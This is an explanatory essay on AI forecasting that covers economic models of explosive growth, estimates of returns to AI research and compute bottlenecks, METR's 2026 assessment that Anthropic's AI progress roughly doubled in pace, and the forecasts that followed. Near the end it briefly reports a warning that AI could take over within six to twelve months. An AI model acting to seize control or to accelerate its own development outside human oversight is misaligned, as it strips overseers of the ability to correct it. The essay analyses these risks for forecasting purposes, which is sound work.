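Growth no longer follows the historical curve, but the mechanism behind that curve may matter again for AI forecasting. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the slowdown as a break in the link from wealth to researchers, and suggests that AI could repair it by turning money into researchers directly. A company that can profit from another machine researcher will usually want to buy one, even in a rich society that may not want more children.

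Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine worker costs $50,000 to build and earns $50,000 a year after running costs and wear. If the owners continuously put 30% of the earnings into new machines, the number of machines grows by 30% a year and doubles every 2.3 years. World output has grown at about 3% a year in recent decades, doubling every 23 years. The machine economy therefore grows at ten times that rate, but its growth is still exponential.

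Growth becomes hyperbolic if the machines also produce ideas that make every machine more productive. This restores the old loop of people, ideas and output, with machines in place of people. Suppose each doubling in the number of machines raises what each one earns by a quarter. The growth rate then also rises by a quarter, so each doubling takes four-fifths as long as the last. The doubling times are 2.3 years, 1.8 years, 1.5 years and so on, and the whole series adds up to less than 12 years.

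In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson defines "explosive" growth as at least 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider a similar acceleration in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They find it plausible if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, but they don't think the evidence justifies high confidence. Work that machines can't speed up, and shortages of energy or materials, might keep growth well below 30% a year.

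Both works are about what AI would do to growth once it could replace people. They don't show when that will happen. A forecaster who accepts their argument still needs a timeline from surveys, compute or measured performance, so the argument isn't an independent check on those dates. It is better evidence about how fast change might come afterwards.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such a process had begun. If computers and software can easily replace workers, firms should spend a growing share of their budgets on this technology as it gets cheaper. Capital's share of national income should then climb towards 100%, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus tested these and similar predictions against economic statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Most of the predictions failed, and he concluded that runaway growth, or an economic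 singularity, was not near.

His data come from before the current generation of AI, so the result is out of date, but the tests are still useful. Hyperbolic growth is hard to tell from ordinary growth in its early years. Capital's share of national income, however, can't rise from under half to nearly all without passing through the values in between, so it should give some warning unless automation happens faster than statistical agencies can measure it.

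### What happens at infinity

A formula no longer describes a real population when it gives an infinite number of people. Südostschweiz (2026) makes this point about the 1960 paper, whose date marks where the formula stops working rather than an event in the world. The same is true of the dates given for infinite output, 2047 and the twelfth year of the invented machine economy.

The formula also stops working long before *T*. Von Foerster's formula has overestimated world population since about 1995, and the growth rate began to depart from it in about 1965. *T* is therefore a poor guide even to when the acceleration will end, although it does set the latest possible date.

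Population stopped following this hyperbola because, in the 1960s, hundreds of millions of couples began deciding to have smaller families, a change the formula did not account for. An economist studying the curve in 1960 could have known that something would intervene before 2026, but would have needed to study families to find out what. Writers who conclude from such infinities that nobody can predict what happens after them need a separate argument about the world. Demographers, for example, can now say quite a lot about the population of 2050, using birth and death rates that the hyperbola left out.

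## What happens to the speed of progress when AI does the research?

An economy of machines can grow only as fast as factories build the machines, but AI software can improve faster. A company that finds a way to run its AI researchers with less computing power can install the new version on chips it already owns and run more of them almost immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on an explosion driven by software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Whether one would happen depends mainly on two opposing effects: more AI researchers find improvements faster, but the remaining improvements are harder to find.

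### The feedback model

Let *R* be all the research on AI software that anyone has done so far, and let *S* be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research work a fixed set of chips can do. The model connects them through one number, *r*, the returns to research:

*S* = *R*ʳ.

Each time total research doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times. It quadruples if *r* is 2 and rises by about 41% if *r* is 0.5.

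While people do the research, *R* grows as fast as they can work. Once AI does all of it, the speed of research is proportional to the number of AI researchers the chips can run, and so to *S*. With a constant *k*,

d*R*/d*t* = *k* × *S* = *k* × *R*ʳ.

Going from 200 units of research to 400 takes twice as much work as going from 100 to 200. But at every stage of the second doubling, *R* is twice what it was at the matching stage of the first, so the workforce is 2ʳ times as large. The second doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2ʳ = 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the first. Here is what follows if the first doubling takes a year (an invented figure).

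| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling of *R*, compared with the last | 1.23 times | the same | 0.81 times |
| First five doublings, in months | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4, 27.6 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4, 5.2 |
| Total time | 7.9 years | 5 years | 3.4 years |
| Gain in software efficiency | 11-fold | 32-fold | 91-fold |

The dividing line is at *r* = 1 because each doubling of research takes twice as much work as the one before. If the workforce has also doubled, the next doubling takes the same time and progress stays exponential. If the workforce has more than doubled, the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. If it has less than doubled, progress slows. In the right-hand column, the formula gives infinity after 5.3 years.

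Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simple example to show how progress could slow down or speed up. One AI system writes a research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months. If each takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes a month and a half, and efficiency in the formula becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so the growing difficulty doesn't rule out an explosion unless it outpaces the growth of the AI workforce.

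Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows down. Eth and Davidson take *r* = 0.7 and suppose that efficiency first doubles in one month. Each further doubling of efficiency takes 35% longer than the last. (The figure in the table is 23% because it is for doublings of research, and at *r* = 0.7 doubling efficiency takes more than one of them.) Five doublings of efficiency, a gain of about thirtyfold, would still fit into ten months.

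### Measuring the returns to research

If *S* = *R*ʳ, efficiency grows *r* times as fast as research. Researchers can estimate *r* from a period when people did all the work by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. In a crude example from Eth and Davidson, the median type of computer algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year over several decades, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which makes *r* about 4.

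Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), of Epoch AI, did this more carefully for several fields, including computer chess and image recognition, using the number of researchers in each field as a proxy for research effort. Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) added language models, for which they counted the people who had published papers. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used image recognition data in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

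The latest estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). It aims to measure the efficiency of running AI systems rather than training them, because running efficiency determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. The main evidence is that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell about 3.2-fold a year, according to an analysis based on the prices of openly available models. Tadepalli pooled this figure with three estimates of training efficiency and got an improvement of 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The estimate is the ratio of the logarithms of these two rates, 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. The GPQA figure alone would have given 1.36.

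| Estimate | Field | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

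Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Language models are the most relevant field, though the result depends on how well the number of authors tracks research effort. The count can omit people who contributed to the progress if the field is defined too narrowly, or include people who didn't if it is defined too broadly. Either mistake biases *r* if the number of people wrongly omitted or included grew at a different rate from the rest of the field.

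A larger problem is that computing power grew enormously over the same years. Some software improvements are worth much more at large scale, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If more computing power made such discoveries possible, the historical *r* overstates what researchers contributed, and *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates also leave out gains made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning and tools. Eth and Davidson thought these omissions could raise *r* to between 1 and 4, then lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for the fixed hardware. That range doesn't settle whether *r* is above or below 1.

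### When AI does only part of the work

The simple model starts when AI does all the research, but AI will probably take over tasks gradually. Davidson modeled this gradual automation in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In his model, the share of cognitive tasks AI can do rises with the effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) used in the largest training run. AI then performs those tasks in the wider economy and in research on chips and software. Research speeds up, investment rises, and the next training run uses more effective compute, so AI can do more tasks.

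Davidson defined takeoff as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them. He gave a 25% chance that this would take less than a year and a 50% chance that it would take less than three. The length of takeoff depends heavily on how much more effective compute the last tasks need than the early ones. If they need 10,000 times as much, closing that gap would take almost four years at effective compute's recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, or 2.7 years if AI's help raised the average rate to 30-fold.

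Including chips makes the feedback stronger but slower to start, because factories have to make the better chips. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had halved the price of computing about seven times, or five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. These returns are far above the threshold of 1, though Eth and Davidson think the figures may be somewhat too high.

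Tadepalli criticises the simple model for treating many weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. If that were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, how much research work a chip can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks without increasing the amount of AI labour.

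Tadepalli measured capability using METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in METR's test suite. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. The estimated return to capability is 3.45, well above 1, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate depends on METR's tasks resembling real AI research, and the success rates of AI agents inside OpenAI and Google give reason to doubt that they do.

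Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli says the 49% reflects only how widely the published inputs vary, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The result is more useful for deciding what to measure. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Measuring this growth rate well would reduce the uncertainty more than measuring the other five inputs together.

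### How many years of progress in one?

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which average to an *r* of about 1.4 across three fields, were right. They assumed that AI does all the research, that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does now, and that nothing else slows progress. Each later doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times faster than today.

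The 76% looks too optimistic. In the simple model, an *r* of 1.4 means each doubling of efficiency takes about 82% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues get a faster acceleration because their averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which fits badly with their own warning that additional researchers duplicate each other's work. At 82%, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is half a year longer than at 76% but still very fast.

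But their starting point may be too cautious. They estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, provided that expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems. Replacing a few thousand people with that many AI researchers should speed up progress sharply even before the feedback takes effect. Eth and Davidson guess that efficiency would then double every month or two, compared with about every six months when they wrote. The jump could be much smaller if the first such systems need hours of computation to match a few seconds of an expert's thought.

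Davidson and Houlden combined the initial jump, the returns to research and a ceiling on software efficiency in one model. They gave about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined gain from chips and software in a year at recent rates, which is 10.7-fold. Three years of progress are therefore a gain of about 1,200-fold, and ten years about 20 billion-fold. Because the ten-year gain is so much larger, it is easy to doubt it while believing in the three-year gain.

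On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that superintelligence arrives in about a year in a toy model by Davidson, if software progress alone can sustain the acceleration. Many of the model's critics reject that assumption.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

The main objection is that AI research takes compute as well as ideas. Researchers have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. If a company has a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them may spend their time waiting for results.

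How much a shortage of compute would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, as a shortage of ovens does in a bakery that keeps hiring bakers.

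The following table uses economists' standard formula for this relationship. Compute stays fixed, both inputs have equal weight, and research output starts at 1.

| Elasticity | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the output of research, which is too little for a software explosion. Research could still speed up greatly at an elasticity just below 1, as the row for 0.9 shows. A growing workforce can't accelerate progress forever at that elasticity, but it could make research hundreds of times faster before reaching a limit.

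Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they collected the number of employees, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the amount of training compute. They checked how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, so researchers and compute looked like good substitutes.

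They also tried a second version, in which research needs experiments close in size to the largest models. This version counts how many such experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute in its largest training runs. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this value is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

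The two results differ because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. The same amount of compute cost far less in 2024 than in 2014, and companies bought much more of it per employee, as they would if compute could replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

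Neither number deserves much confidence. The data set has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate records of research compute. They took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this is equivalent to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio did change. Tadepalli's calculation doesn't help here, because it covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments.

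Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run GPT-3-sized experiments. Whitfill and Wu respond in the second version of their paper that the same improvement also makes the largest models more powerful, so an experiment near the frontier still uses as large a share of the chips as before. The dispute is then about whether researchers need to keep running experiments near the frontier as it advances or can learn what they need from smaller models.

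There is some evidence that small experiments can substitute for large ones, since OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. However, Whitfill and Wu show that if experiments can be run at a thousandth of full scale and that fraction never changes, a company gets a one-time thousandfold increase in the number of experiments, but the condition for an explosion stays the same. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. They might manage this, since they could also put a vast amount of careful thought into catching bugs before a run starts, choosing more informative tests and stopping each one as soon as the result is clear. They might also focus on methods that need little compute, such as prompting.

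These replies are plausible but mostly guesses about what very capable AI would discover. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing data can't settle the question. Companies could test it now by giving some research teams much less compute than others and comparing how far they get.

### Training time and the ceiling on efficiency

Training time may also limit how quickly new generations of AI appear, since the longest runs now take three months or more. If runs stayed that long, a company could train at most four generations a year from scratch, however many AI researchers it had. It could still improve a model between full training runs through fine-tuning and better tools, though nobody knows how much that would help.

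A company could also use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, the company can cut a run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Suppose the first run takes three months and each later one takes 80% as long as the last. However many runs there were, they would take less than 15 months in total, so training time wouldn't stop the acceleration. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But efficiency used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve capability, and if *r* is only slightly above 1, there may be little to spare for shorter runs.

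Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so *r* must eventually fall below 1 and reach zero at the physical limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability. They expect the first AI that can fully automate AI research to need far more computation in training than a human brain performs before adulthood, which would leave a lot of room for improvement.

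Estimates of the ceiling are little more than informed guesses. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors explains that they asked people how software might become more efficient than the brain and how large the gains could be, then had others review the results. The author concedes that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would make extremely large explosions more likely.

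The ceiling affects how far an explosion goes much more than how long it lasts. Suppose efficiency first doubles in one month and, for simplicity, that *r* stays at 1.3 until progress stops. Software would then reach a ceiling of a thousandfold improvement after 5.4 months and a ceiling of a billionfold improvement after 6.7 months. Misjudging the ceiling by a factor of a million would therefore change the end date by about six weeks.

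## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI can speed up research long before it does all of the work. If it already saves researchers enough time, progress should be faster than before, and the difference should be visible in a company's records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can check only part of the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

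### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but it used free tokens (AI usage that customers pay for) from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists the data METR saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and gains in algorithmic efficiency. METR also interviewed about fifteen key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

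The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Thezvi concedes that without these three, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old speed. Anthropic had already published an acceleration of 1.7 times in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it added the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

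METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, central estimate | 1.9 times |
| The same, 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 times |
| The same, across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
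| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

The central estimate means that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. If the low end of the range in the third row is right, there was hardly any acceleration to explain.

METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked smaller than it was, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide. A third possibility is that Anthropic sped up more than the others.

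All these figures concern well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, so they can overstate a model's ability. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so the figures could err in either direction.

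### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR's staff had thought a clear acceleration in AI progress would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on ever more computing power. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so an acceleration there would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input, and work done by AI is the obvious candidate.

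METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". It calls this estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Its interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there are some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

A doubled pace is not by itself a sign that AI is improving AI. An earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when, as Epoch AI notes, developers were also giving models more computation when answering and using more reinforcement learning. People could have found another such improvement in 2025.

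Computing power might also explain more of the acceleration than METR's finding suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute, and argues that compute for experiments is a likely driver. A company that gives its researchers many more chips to test ideas on should find improvements sooner, with or without AI assistants. METR considered experiment compute when it looked for bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so nobody outside can tell how much of the acceleration METR attributed to each cause.

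### What Anthropic's staff say

The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is double the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains do not translate into equal gains for the company.

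METR had made similar complaints in May 2026, when it found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk and criticised its sample size and question framing (METR, 2026). A separate METR survey that spring (METR, 2026) shows how much wording matters. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the *value* of that work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

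Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate gains in productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this is almost certainly more than the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

Kwa (2026) nonetheless argues that the code figure implies a large gain. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, then in every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is a strong one. People tend to write less concisely when typing takes no effort, so code written by Claude may also be less concise.

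In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

### Why 1.7 times the progress is so much

If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of it is 0.72. The part due to AI alone therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project use this figure, and stress that it means much more than staff who are 1.7 times as productive. (It is a different quantity from the 1.7 in the Haiku documentation, which covers the whole acceleration.)

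The pace of AI progress depends on more than staff productivity. Some progress comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers do not make those grow faster. If training compute grows 3.6-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Epoch AI's earlier data, software contributes about 46% of total progress, measured in doublings. For overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast, software would have to improve 2.5 times as fast (1 + 0.7 ÷ 0.46).

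Software research needs experiments as well as staff. If the two contribute equally and the compute for experiments stays fixed, research output rises with the square root of staff productivity. Staff would then need to be more than six times as productive to increase output 2.5-fold.

| Staff productivity | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
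| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |

On these assumptions, employees could be right that they are 12 times as productive even though the company's progress has only doubled. The agreement is not very reassuring, because the equal weights are invented and a different split could make the same 12 imply much more or much less progress. The table does show that a doubling of researchers' output in the second quarter, which Kwa concludes took place, would have been hard to see in benchmark scores.

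### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project published its new forecast on 10 November, five days after METR's report. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even his version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. After METR's report, all the forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

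They used several methods, which gave the following dates.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported productivity exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

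The first method assumes that AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate and how, keeps improving at the recent pace, with no further acceleration.

The last method uses the group's existing model, which simulates many possible futures with different values for the uncertain quantities. The forecasters discarded every run that didn't match METR's findings and looked at when SAR arrived in the rest. This method gives the earliest date because, in those runs, AI typically had roughly as much research taste as the median human researcher by September 2026, and automation kept speeding up development. The dates moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because this meant the speed-up had been growing more slowly than in most of the runs that matched METR's findings.

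The forecast is sensitive to that earlier figure. The excess over the old pace grows from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, or 3.5-fold in six months. Two more half-years of the same growth would make progress almost ten times as fast as the old pace by November 2027. If the figure for May were 1.4 instead of 1.2, the same calculation would give only about three times. (The group's model is more elaborate than this, but nobody measured the speed-up in May precisely enough to rule out either number.)

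A more basic problem is that filtering the model assumes both the model and the observation are right. When an event seems to happen after a model gave it less than a 4% chance, something unlikely may have occurred, but the model or the observation may also be wrong. Filtering keeps the model's structure and relies on runs that the forecasters had considered very unlikely three months earlier.

Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model, including wrong values for its inputs and wrong assumptions about how research works. The first possible mistake they consider involves coding systems that fall just short of the automated coder. If such systems already speed up research a great deal, large gains can come before a company can do without its engineers. But they call this analysis very preliminary and reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

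The observation could also be inaccurate. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1.24 times, within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi. In that case, there would be little reason to revise anything.

Agreement among the methods in the table is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic and two rely on what its staff say about themselves. Before METR's report, other models had forecast later dates. In February 2026, Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures model, with only eight parameters, forecast 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

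### Could the loop still be too weak?

In September 2026, Naam argued that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises his case. He pointed to OpenAI data showing that AI automated only short pieces of research. He expected diminishing returns to make each gain in capability produce a smaller speed-up than the last, so that faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

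METR's findings count most clearly against Naam's last point, because they rest partly on evidence from models he could not have known about. They also weaken the conclusion he drew from his first point. METR agrees that AI mostly assists people and rarely works alone, but if its estimate is right, that assistance nearly doubled the pace. The low success rates Naam reported in November for long research tasks are therefore compatible with a large speed-up, though they suggest that SAR is further away than the benchmarks imply.

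His argument about diminishing returns is harder to judge. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or compute would become a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. However, its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this conclusion. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has become more expensive. They conclude from an economic model of the feedback that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

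The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where in about three years models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem. Both fields contain many fairly easy discoveries that nobody has had the persistence to look for. But a computer can check a proof almost at once, while many ideas in AI research can only be tested with an expensive training run.

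A faster pace can also be real without being self-sustaining. Suppose every 10 units of progress made by people enable AI to add 4 more, those 4 lead to another 1.6, and so on. The sum is

10 + 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7.

Progress would then level off at about 1.7 times its earlier speed. If each step added 90% as much speed as the one before, progress would level off at ten times its earlier speed. At 100%, the sum has no limit, and the loop could keep accelerating without extra help from people.

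METR's estimate alone can't establish that the loop is safely below that point, because any finite speed-up corresponds to a fraction under 100%. The important question is whether the fraction rises as models improve. A speed-up of 1.2 times corresponds to 17% and one of 1.7 times to 41%, so if AI Futures' figures for May and November were both right, the loop got much stronger in six months. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper in METR's *Notes* that models whether feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

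### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR submitted a full report of about a hundred pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose when a finding depended on redacted material. It admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The evidence was hard to interpret even for people who saw all of it, since much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible readings and METR's own team disagreed about it.

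Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding methods, but a weaker one for hiding total effects, which give a competitor much less to copy.

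*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much a redaction can change. In a report published in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it implied a firmer upper limit than Anthropic had set privately.

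When METR's report came out, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors might welcome news of fast progress, while regulators might not, so it is unclear which way this would have biased the company. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but readers cannot confirm it. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full report.

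### Reactions since the report

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work. He promised a report from Anthropic within weeks that would include where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to what its models can do.

That question was already in dispute. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra went further and wrote that, on her reading, the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

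OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That is later than the AI Futures Project's date for SAR, although the two milestones may not be equally demanding. *2027*, on the personal blog therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI rated its latest Astra model "High" for self-improvement in a document of 17 November. It also reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was starting to get onto the treadmill of recursive self-improvement, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects further acceleration over the next year. These remarks show what the companies expect, but they include no measurement that could be compared with METR's.

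Christiano now considers extremely rapid progress likely very soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz summarises him as warning that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and as calling for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting, and others should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies first described what they were seeing.

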